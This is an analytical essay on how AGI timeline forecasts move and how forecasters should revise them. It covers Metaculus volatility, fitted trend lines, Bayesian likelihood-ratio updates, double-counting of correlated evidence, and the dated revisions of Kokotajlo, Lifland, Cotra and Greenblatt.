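Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed on most of this. One-point changes in most weeks are consistent with some reasonable models but not others. Lawrence's model, in which no evidence arrives until the end, rarely fits a well-informed forecaster, because news about AI keeps coming and some of it matters. Occasional ten-point jumps don't eliminate the small changes, as long as the jumps account for less than half of the total movement. Kwa and Lawrence advised against trying to make a one-point change every week, since that would mean fixating on individual news stories.

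The calculation is more useful as an upper limit on how often a forecast should move. Another commenter noticed that their probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves in five-point steps should expect to make about 100 of them before the question is settled, or ten a year if that takes ten years. One step every two weeks is 26 a year, more than two and a half times that rate. The commenter suspected that most of the swings came from rethinking old arguments rather than from news, and concluded that they were changing their mind too much.

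For AGI dates, how often a forecaster can consistently revise depends on how soon the evidence will arrive. The same limit of 0.25 applies to a forecaster who gives AGI an even chance by 2100 and to one who gives it an even chance by 2036. If the evidence were spread evenly over the rest of the century, 2,500 one-point steps would come to about 34 a year, or two every three weeks. Someone who expects the next few years to resolve most of the question could reasonably revise much more often now, but should expect their forecast to change less afterwards.

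## How volatile are the forecasts, and do past revisions predict the next?

AGI forecasts often move by years within a few months and then move back. In March 2023, after Metaculus forecasts had been getting earlier for over a year, someone extrapolated the trend and got AGI in October 2025, or in October 2023 using only recent forecasts. Both dates passed without AGI. Past revisions predict the next one poorly because they reflect noise and late reactions to old news as well as real news.

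### Three reasons a forecast moves

Forecasts move when forecasters learn something new. They also move because of noise, since people give slightly different answers on different days and the group that answers changes. The third reason is slow absorption, in which forecasters take weeks or years to act on evidence that was already available.

Suppose some news justifies raising the probability of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 60%. A forecaster who absorbs it immediately moves once, by 20 points. A slow forecaster who closes a fifth of the remaining gap each week goes to 44%, then 47%, then 50%, and anyone who has watched two of these steps can predict the third. Total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes as in Augenblick and Rabin's rule, is about 0.004 for the slow climb and 0.04 for the single jump.

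Noise has the opposite effect. If a forecaster's real view stays at 40% but their reports typically miss it by five points in either direction, an unusually high report will probably be followed by a lower one. Each new report adds 0.005 to the movement on average. Fifty reports add 0.25, which is as much as a consistent forecaster starting at 50% should expect in total before the question is settled.

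| Reason for the movement | Average next change after a rise | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence, absorbed at once | None | Matches the fall in uncertainty |
| Noise | A fall | Too much |
| Slow absorption | A further rise | Too little |

These patterns are averages over many questions, and a single series can be misleading. Noise and slow absorption of new information can also cancel each other out, so a series with both may look sound.

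A forecaster's comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, is a good example of noise. The forecaster first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after looking at their numbers more closely, decided they were close to Lifland on two of the main milestones. The correction came mostly from thinking harder, and the forecaster added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

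### The lines that reached 2023 and 2025

Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's 2023 post, fitted a straight line to Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system would arrive, plotted against the dates on which people made them. The predicted arrival date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, on 9 October 2025 the crowd would be predicting that AGI would arrive that same day. When fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards, the line fell by 16 years per year and reached that point on 31 October 2023.

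Gabe M said the first result assumed forecasters would keep revising at the same rate, but they did not. In August 2025, two months before the later of the two dates, the Metaculus median was July 2032. The question was still open in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy and in the July 2026 Metaculus list, which showed a median of October 2032.

The method is sensitive to where the data begin. Leaving out the forecasts from before 2022 almost tripled the slope and moved the result by nearly two years. Even downloading the data again changed the slope from 6.5 to 5.5 and moved the meeting point by four months. A line fitted at the end of 2021 would have implied that AGI would never arrive, because the forecast date was then receding faster than time was passing. The median for the easier question moved from 2032 to 2047 in the eleven months to October 2021, or about 16 years per calendar year.

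The longer line also fit the forecast at the time poorly. In late March 2023, the line was at about 2040, while the actual median was 2033. Applying the same slope to the actual median gives October 2024, a year earlier than Gabe M's result.

A straight line may also be the wrong shape if, as the commenter dsj suggested, most of the fall was a single step in early 2022. Suppose a forecast stays at 2055 for a year, drops to 2035 overnight and stays there for another year. A line fitted to those two years falls by 15 years per year, even though the forecast moved on only one day. The real fall took longer than a day, but the example shows how little we can predict from a fitted slope.

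Even if the line had fitted well, forecasters would have had no reason to follow it. If they expect the same chance of AGI every year, a median ten years away implies a yearly chance of about 7%, a median one year away implies 50%, and a median one month away implies near certainty. To stay on the line, Metaculus users would have had to become certain, on schedule, that AGI was imminent, whatever AI developers did in the meantime.

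### Is Metaculus slow to update?

Gabe M's method assumed the trend would continue, but the trend may have existed only because the crowd was slow to update. Alexander raised this concern about a Metaculus forecast on the war in Ukraine, which had fallen almost every day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes him as saying that investors would eventually bet against a share price that fell this steadily, and their bets would stop the decline.

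Alexander suggested that old forecasts might be responsible. Suppose the early forecasters all say 80%, and events then make 10% the right answer. If a few new people forecast 10% each day and the early forecasters never update, the average falls slowly for weeks without any further news. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. It also uses a median, which in this example would stay at 80% until the new forecasts outweighed the old ones and then drop to 10% at once. For the median to decline smoothly, there must be forecasts between 10% and 80%, or evidence that arrives gradually.

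The other explanation is that a forecast with a deadline can rationally decline day after day. One commenter gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The forecast starts at 65% and, if no zero comes up, falls every day until it reaches 0%. Share prices can also drift steadily for good reason. If one company offers $200 a share for another whose shares trade at $100, the price may jump to $170 and then rise gradually towards $200 as the deal becomes less likely to collapse.

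*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* also tested the suspicion on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether one day's change predicted the next. A fall usually followed a rise, which suggests noise. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed any momentum. For those, the correlation between one day's change and the next was roughly 0.1, which means that one day's change explained about 1% of the variation in the next day's. The effect had disappeared by the second day.

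This result is reassuring about ordinary questions, but it leaves the AGI questions largely untested. Someone who entered 2060 in 2021 and didn't return until 2023 would pull the median later for two years, and a comparison of consecutive days would hardly detect it. Stale forecasts may therefore have slowed the median's decline in 2022. Any backlog had little visible effect after the spring of 2023. The general median was between October 2031 and about 2033 in readings from that spring, and July 2032 in the copy from no later than December 2024.

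Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains how to tell sluggish forecasters from rational ones whose forecasts drift. He was answering a post in which Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Events that sluggish forecasters call 80% likely will happen more than 80% of the time. Their first forecasts on a question may be well calibrated, but later ones will become increasingly underconfident as the evidence they haven't absorbed builds up. Checking this requires a long record of questions with known answers, which nobody has for AGI.

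The same problem applies to anyone who held short timelines before 2022 and takes the crowd's later shift as proof of better judgment. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd considers 90% likely. An overconfident forecaster says 99% for all of them. Nine happen, and the crowd moves towards the overconfident forecaster as each one approaches. That forecaster seems to have been ahead of the crowd nine times out of ten, yet has a worse Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090, because relative to the crowd's score, the one miss raises theirs by more than the nine successes lower it.

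Lewis also expects drift in forecasts of dates, which usually have a long tail of late possibilities. In the Metaculus copy from August 2025, the middle half of the probability for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041, extending less than five years before the median but more than nine years after it. With such a distribution, Lewis would expect the average date to move slowly towards the most likely years most of the time and occasionally to jump much later. A sound forecaster would often make a long run of small moves towards earlier dates, and such a run is no reason to expect the next move to go the same way.

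### Eight years or 42.6 months?

Metaculus users also forecast the time between some of these milestones, and their answers seem inconsistent. In March 2023, Christopher King, commenting on Leong's post, noticed that they expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI. But their median dates for weakly general and general AI were about eight years apart. Superintelligence should take at least as long as general AI, yet the crowd seemed to expect it in less than half the time.

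*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found a similar mismatch in other readings. The two medians, April 2026 and January 2031, were 57 months apart, while the forecast wait from weak AGI to superintelligence was about 26 months. In the Metaculus copy from December 2024 or earlier, the medians were again 57 months apart, but the forecast wait was 42 months.

One reply was that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. One forecaster can consistently hold all three of the medians that King noticed. In the table, this forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely, and superintelligence is assumed, for simplicity, to arrive at the same time as general AI.

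| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI and superintelligence | Wait between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, long wait | 2 years away | 10 years away | 8 years |
| Early start, short wait | 2 years away | 5.5 years away | 3.5 years |
| Late start, short wait | 7 years away | 10.5 years away | 3.5 years |
| Median | 2 years away | 10 years away | 3.5 years |

The median dates for the two milestones are eight years apart, but the median wait between them is 3.5 years. The average wait, 5 years, does equal the difference between the average dates, which are 3.7 and 8.7 years away.

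So the three numbers don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But the example works only because it has superintelligence arriving at the same time as general AI, and any delay between the two would make the numbers harder to reconcile. Other commenters offered explanations that seem at least as likely. Different people may have answered each question, some may have forgotten to update one forecast when they changed another, and there may be too few motivated forecasters to remove such discrepancies. If so, an AGI median can be years away from what the same crowd would say after comparing all its answers, and a shift of a year or two may just be a correction.

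### Do forecasters change their minds too much?

Testing whether forecasters move too much requires many questions with known answers. Augenblick and Rabin tested three large collections. In each, they divided the total movement in the forecasts by the total fall in uncertainty. The result should be close to 1 for consistent forecasters.

| Forecasts | Number of forecasts | Number of events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
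|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| An algorithm that predicts baseball games in progress | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair's betting odds during sports matches | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin considered it implausible that random reporting errors caused this excess, because the errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when a forecaster's real view was 50%.

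Volunteers who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 among all volunteers and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. A person's past revisions therefore help predict how large the next ones will be relative to what the person has learned, but they are much less useful for predicting direction.

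The volunteers were paid to take part but not for accuracy, while Betfair traders lose money on bad bets. Much of the small excess in the betting odds came from very small trades, and excluding them lowered the ratio from 1.05 to 1.01. Combining many people's opinions and making them lose money for mistakes may remove most of the excess, though sports matches also differ from world events in many ways. Metaculus combines opinions but rewards accuracy with points, so these results don't show whether its forecasts behave more like the volunteers' or the bettors'.

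A good calibration record doesn't rule out excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets all previous evidence and reports only what the latest piece suggests. This person's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, yet their opinion swings back and forth forever.

AGI forecasters may do worse than the volunteers. Most AI news is only weak evidence about a date ten or twenty years away. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence, both in their experiment and in betting and financial markets. Nobody has measured this effect in AGI forecasts.

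The main obstacle is that the test can't use median dates, which make up most of the record. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, solve this by choosing a fixed threshold and tracking the share of the forecast distribution below it. For AGI, that share could be the probability of arrival before April 2030. The first forecast determines how much this probability should move in total, and an analyst can compare that amount with the actual movement. Foster and Stine also show how to smooth forecasts that move too much, which reduces their average squared error.

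One large swing in the Metaculus record allows a rough version of this check. The median date for general AI was July 2032 in the copy from no later than December 2024, April 2030 in February 2025, and July 2032 again in August 2025. A straight line between the 25% and 50% dates in the August copy gives about a 38% chance of arrival by April 2030. If the crowd held much the same view at the end of 2024, its probability of arrival by April 2030 rose from about 38% to 50% and then fell back.

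Those two changes add up to a movement of about 0.03. A consistent forecaster who starts at 38% should expect a total of about 0.24 by April 2030, when the answer will be known. The swing therefore accounted for roughly an eighth of the expected movement in about an eighth of the time. Three readings miss any smaller swings in between, so the true figure is higher. Still, the median moved more than two years earlier and then returned to the same month, which looks much more erratic than the change in probability behind it.

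### Kokotajlo and Lifland change direction

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published many dated median forecasts and usually gave reasons for them, so readers can distinguish revisions based on new information from noise and from late reactions to older information. The AI Futures Project collected the figures below. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts used other definitions.

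| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's revisions toward earlier dates include all three kinds of movement. In July 2022 he responded to new evidence, the scores on MATH and MMLU that he and the crowd had badly underestimated. His larger move, from 2050 to 2038 by January 2024, is harder to classify because he no longer remembers exactly what caused it. He thinks it was probably GPT-4 and perhaps "further digesting" Cotra's revision, which was well over a year old by then. He thinks he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he had been spending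 time around people with shorter timelines. He may have heard good arguments from them, but he may also have been following their views.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later after publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland attributed his July revision to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. A July 2026 update, with more data, raised the figure to about 75%.

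That ten-point rise was smaller than the differences produced by averaging the original data in different ways. Grouping the predictions by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reasons to prefer the lower figures, but another careful analyst could have concluded that the scenario was nearly on schedule from the same evidence.

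In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. Anyone who extended that trend would have concluded that AGI would never come, because the forecast date was moving later by more than a year each year. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

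A much larger revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

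The main reason was a METR report on how fast AI was advancing at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

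If the measurement is right, a result so unlikely under a model is a good reason for a large revision. But the measurement is uncertain. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24, which is much less surprising. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence before publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate.

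The blogger Zvi argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many of the November revisions were late, because the AI companies had already described their acceleration in public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These criticisms can both be right, because someone who ignores evidence for months may overshoot when they respond to it.

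Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence on the other side, comparing forecasts with data on how AI performs real work at OpenAI and Google. It found that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the only company in METR's report, so both findings may be correct. Someone who revised in November on METR's evidence alone was assuming either that Anthropic's experience applied more widely or that one company was enough to justify the revision.

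The median dates that Lifland and colleagues got in November ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method, though the evidence hardly differed. The earliest came from their full model after they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and the latest came from extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them.

### A moving median in a wide forecast

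These revisions show that a single median is less precise than it looks. Within two years, Kokotajlo's forecasts went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and back to a likely breakthrough in 2027, although the milestone changed along the way. A reader who treated any of these years as a firm prediction would have thought he was repeatedly wrong. But he had always described his forecast as very uncertain, and a forecast with a wide spread should move when evidence comes in.

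The Metaculus forecast from August 2025 gives a rough idea of how far the average date might move in a year. The middle half of that forecast spanned 14 years, which would mean a standard deviation of about ten years if it were a bell curve. For a consistent forecaster, the expected squared movement of the average date equals the expected fall in the variance. If one year's evidence removed a tenth of the variance, the average date would typically move by about three years. The real figure is probably larger, because the forecast has a long right tail that a bell curve ignores.

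The median for general AI has moved by about that much since the spring of 2023, ranging from April 2030 to April 2033 in the available readings. That whole range lies well inside the middle half of the August 2025 forecast. Volatility on this scale therefore isn't evidence against such a wide forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is centred on the right years.

The forecast also won't necessarily narrow every year. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its dates more certain, one of its forecasters answered that it should on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up". If AI progress disappointed, the probability would move into the long tail and spread over more years, leaving the forecaster less sure of the date.

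## How should a forecaster revise when near-term forecasts shift fast?

When other people's timelines move by years within a few months, a forecaster can work out how much to revise their own by comparing how likely the evidence behind the move would be if AI progress were fast with how likely it would be if progress were slow. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are judgments, and a forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice or change which milestone they are forecasting without noticing.

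### A worked revision

A forecaster at the start of 2022 might use Davidson's milestone of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more than a human would be paid. Writing the milestone down keeps the forecaster from later mistaking a change in its wording for new evidence.

The forecaster thinks AGI has a 6% chance of arriving each year if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. They think fast progress is 30% likely. The weighted average gives a 17% chance of AGI by the start of 2030, 32% by 2040 and 49% by 2060.

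A year then passes without AGI. This was 94% likely if progress is fast and 99% likely if it is slow, so the odds of fast progress fall from 30:70 to 28.2:69.3, a probability of about 29%. There is also one less year for AGI to arrive before each date. All three probabilities therefore drop slightly before the forecaster considers any news.

That year, language models also scored far above expectations on MATH and MMLU. Suppose the forecaster thinks results at least this good had a 30% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is three, so the odds of fast to slow progress become 84.6:69.3, which makes fast progress 55% likely.

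| Forecast | Start of 2022 | After a year without AGI | After the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast progress | 30% | 29% | 55% |
| AGI by 2030 | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| AGI by 2040 | 32% | 30% | 43% |
| AGI by 2060 | 49% | 48% | 63% |
| Median date | 2061 | 2063 | 2045 |

The median moves 16 years earlier, about as far as the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved, even though a ratio of three is only moderately strong evidence.

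The hard part is choosing the 30% and the 10%. The crowd in Steinhardt's contest gave Minerva's score on MATH less than a 5% chance, but the forecaster shouldn't simply use that as the second figure, because a jump like that on a new benchmark could also happen under slow progress. If the forecaster thinks the results had a 20% chance under slow progress, the ratio is only 1.5, and the chance of AGI by 2040 rises to 34% instead of 43%. Forecasters should try several values and report the range.

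The forecaster also has to include disappointing results, such as the slow progress on altered photographs in Steinhardt's contest. Someone who remembers only MATH will get a ratio that is too high.

### How much evidence did Cotra's revision need?

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds went from 15:85 to 35:65, which requires a likelihood ratio of about three. Cotra did this calculation herself and attributed the ratio to her observations and further thinking combined. The required ratio is slightly higher because two years had passed without transformative AI. If she had originally put one percentage point on arrival before August 2022, her odds by then would have fallen to 14:85, and the required ratio would be 3.3.

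Cotra's observations probably can't account for the whole shift. She had already given an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually work. Suppose that, if scaling doesn't work, there was a 30% chance that progress would visibly stall within those two years. The lack of a stall then raises her 80% to 85%, and her 15% for 2036 to about 16%. To explain the rest, the surprising benchmark scores would need a likelihood ratio of nearly three. That figure is defensible, but Cotra wasn't sure how much the scores should move her, and the slow commercial uptake of language models was evidence for longer timelines.

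Much of the rest came from her lower bar for "transformative", which isn't evidence about AI. To separate the effect of a new definition from the effect of evidence, a forecaster can answer the old question alongside the new one. Cotra didn't publish such an answer, but suppose that in 2022 she would have put a 28% chance on AI meeting her 2020 bar by 2036. The rise from 15% to 28% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2. The rise from 28% to 35% would come from the definition alone, so other forecasters shouldn't update on it.

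Forecasters should also separate corrections of past errors from updates on new evidence. Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The cleanest way to handle such a mistake is to recalculate the old forecast with the right figure before applying the new evidence. Otherwise, readers may think that the correction reflects recent progress.

### Counting the same progress twice

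Suppose two new models both beat expectations, and each had a 60% chance of doing so if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. If the results are independent given the speed of progress, the chance of both is 36% under fast progress and 9% under slow progress, so the pair is four times as likely under fast progress. But if both models come from the same scaling trend, the second may succeed whenever the first does. The chance of both is then 60% under fast progress and 30% under slow progress, so the pair is only twice as likely, the same as one result alone.

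Most cases fall between these extremes. The general rule for two results, *E*₁ and *E*₂, is

ratio for both = [*P*(*E*₁ given fast) / *P*(*E*₁ given slow)] × [*P*(*E*₂ given fast and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ given slow and *E*₁)]

The forecaster therefore has to judge the second result in light of the first. Suppose that, given the first model's success, the second had a 90% chance of succeeding under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress. Its success then multiplies the odds of fast progress over slow progress by only 1.125.

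Chinchilla, PaLM, Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were all large language models, and Minerva was PaLM with extra training. A forecaster who counts each of the five as a separate factor of two multiplies the odds by 32, which raises a 15% forecast to 85%. Counting the first as a factor of two and each of the others as a factor of 1.125 multiplies the odds by 3.2, which raises 15% to 36%.

People can also give independent evidence too little weight. In a card-drawing experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who saw three independent draws at once reacted too little to the number of draws. Evidence from a separate source, such as an unexpected fall in chip prices, deserves nearly its full weight. A forecaster should discount new evidence only to the extent that earlier evidence had already made it likely.

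### When is someone else's revision evidence?

Another person's revision is evidence when they know something you don't. Suppose a colleague with no stake in the matter moves from 20% to 40% on AGI by 2040 after seeing an unreleased model. Their odds have risen by a factor of about 2.7. If you trust their judgment and have seen nothing similar, your own odds should rise by roughly the same factor.

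If the colleague was reacting to a public model that you have already tried, the right factor is close to one. Ten people who each revise by a factor of 2.7 after the same release are all responding to the same evidence. Multiplying their factors would give about 18,000, far more than one chatbot release could justify.

Some revisions from 2023 combined public and private evidence. Bengio drew on what he had learned from his own training method, which was new to other researchers, and on ChatGPT, which they had also seen. The revisions of November 2026 raise the same issue. The METR researchers who had worked inside Anthropic saw evidence that the company later redacted, so their opinion reflects information missing from their published report. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on that report, so someone who has read it should not count their revision as equally strong additional evidence.

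People at AI companies often know the most, but some of them also benefit from excitement about AI. Suppose a company would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time when its staff believe it and 60% of the time when they don't. The announcement then raises the odds that the staff believe it by a factor of only 1.5, and the odds that AGI is near by even less.

Another forecaster's revision based on public facts can still be useful if they interpret those facts better than you do. You may learn of an argument you missed, which you should then weigh. If the forecaster can't fully explain the change, as Lifland couldn't with his shift from 2050 to 2038, it is hard to know whether your forecast already accounts for their reasons.

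### Greenblatt revises in both directions

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained why he had revised his forecast for AI that could fully automate AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

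Greenblatt's timeline lengthened even though AI had been improving faster than before. On METR's tasks, the length of task that AI could complete half the time had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought much faster progress was quite possible, perhaps enough to reach eight-hour tasks by then, because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training. That jump didn't come. His revision depended on how the results compared with what he would expect to see if full automation were to arrive by 2029, and it roughly halved his odds of that happening.

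On the other hand, he argued that another year of fast progress made it less likely that AI would soon hit a ceiling, which raised the chance of arrival by 2033. He gave this less weight than the disappointment, and his 2033 figure fell by only five points.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too much to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. This is a fair objection to any revision that follows a single release, but it applies less here because he relied on the trend across all the models of 2025.

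In April 2026 he changed direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his new chance of full automation by the end of 2028 as a bit below 30%. That is nearly double his previous figure and multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, but he didn't consider that much of a reason to revise, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations he had already raised, and those raised expectations are the right baseline for judging a second result from the same trend.

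Greenblatt had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the AI could easily check its own work. He estimated that AI could handle tasks of this kind about 20 times longer than those it could handle on METR's tests, whereas he had expected them to be four times longer. But he found that AI still had poor judgment on less clearly defined work, and that its judgment was improving more slowly. Some of his evidence came from his own experiments and other groups' unpublished results, so other forecasters had more reason to take his revision seriously than if he had only tried the same models they had.

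A reader's comment on an AI Futures Project post shows how to check a revision like this. Using a faster doubling time for METR's measure, the reader calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks about six months earlier than Greenblatt had projected after GPT-5, but his median for full automation had moved two years earlier. The other year and a half had to come from other assumptions, such as a shorter gap between month-long tasks and full automation.

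Greenblatt's probability for the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to nearly 30% in about fifteen months. Both changes are modest by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, which sums their squares. They total about 0.03, a sixth of the 0.19 that a consistent forecaster starting at 25% should expect by the time the question resolves. Greenblatt himself calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

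He also stated his expectations in advance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. But he still expected that by early 2027 AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. A forecaster who writes down such expectations beforehand can't later claim that impressive but expected systems were a surprise.

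### Hold still, copy the crowd or extrapolate?

Many people don't have time for these calculations and use simpler policies: they can keep their old date, adopt the crowd's new one, or go past it because they expect the crowd to keep moving. The table applies each policy to four movements in the Metaculus record. "Extrapolate" means adding the crowd's latest change again, and the last column gives the crowd's median at a later reading.

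| Movement in the crowd's median | Hold | Adopt | Extrapolate | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, November 2020 to October 2021 | 2032 | 2047 | 2062 | early 2032 (April 2022) |
| Weakly general AI, 12 April to 19 June 2022 | 2036 | early 2029 | 2022 | late 2027 (December 2022) |
| General AI, early 2022 to November 2022 | 2057 | 2040 | 2023 | late 2031 (spring 2023) |
| General AI, November 2022 to spring 2023 | 2040 | late 2031 | 2023 | late 2032 (July 2026) |

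Holding still came closest in the first case, and adopting the crowd's date came closest in the second and fourth. In the third, adopting and extrapolating missed by about the same amount in opposite directions. The comparison is biased toward adopting because it measures each policy against the crowd's own later opinion. Nobody yet knows which date was closest to the truth.

Leaving a forecast unchanged is right for someone who, like Kokotajlo, had expected the news. It also protects against noise. A person who ignored Metaculus from November 2020 to late April 2022 missed a 15-year rise and a 15-year fall, which cancelled out. But it is wrong when the old forecast depended on something that turned out to be false. Anyone who put AGI in the 2050s because they expected language models to stay poor at mathematics had to reconsider after Minerva.

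Adopting the crowd's date makes most sense for someone who has no view of their own and little time to form one. The crowd has read more papers than they have, and in the spring of 2023 its date for general AI was within about a year of where it stood three years later. But copying the crowd also means copying its flaws, including the effect of newcomers and any information cascade, and its milestone may not be the one that matters to the forecaster. The crowd's date can also move quickly, as it did for weakly general AI, which went from 2036 on 12 April 2022 to early 2032 nine days later.

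Opinion can also shift when the pace of technology hasn't changed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) compares the mood about AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. By Wiblin's account, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, when many timelines shortened sharply, and then two to three times faster from September 2024, though other ways of reading the data show a smaller acceleration. Yet by October 2025 the mood was pessimistic. Wiblin prepared a video on why timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he released it. Steady progress can still justify a shorter timeline for someone who expected a slowdown, so people weren't necessarily wrong to shorten theirs in 2022. But anyone who copied the prevailing mood in October 2025 would have lengthened their timeline during a period of unusually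 fast progress.

Extrapolating is reasonable if the crowd absorbs news slowly, because its forecast will then keep moving in the same direction. In June 2022 this policy would have got the direction right, since the median for weakly general AI did keep falling, but it would have badly overestimated the size of the fall. The median had fallen about seven years in ten weeks, and at that pace it would have reached the current date in August. All three extrapolations from 2022 and 2023 in the table put the milestone within about a year, much like the fitted lines that reached 2023 and 2025.

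Extrapolating a measurement of AI, as Greenblatt did with METR's doubling times, is more reasonable because companies can keep adding computing power and training regardless of what forecasters believe. Even so, the forecaster needs a reason to think the trend will last. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028.

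### What studies of forecasters found

Researchers have studied which revision habits are associated with accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within months. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 people who worked alone in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The tournament had 481 questions, mostly about world politics, and the median question stayed open for 81 days. The researchers split each person's questions randomly into halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

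Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made rare, large ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. The average revision was 20 percentage points. A forecaster whose typical revision was 10 points had a predicted Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.39 for one whose typical revision was 31 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5.

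Making revisions smaller does not by itself make forecasts more accurate. The people who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the scores became up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. People who revised often did not start with better forecasts, but their advantage grew as the questions went on, probably because they took in more information.

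A forecaster who made a careless guess in 2021 about when AGI would arrive may need to make one large revision. Revising in small steps would only delay the correction.

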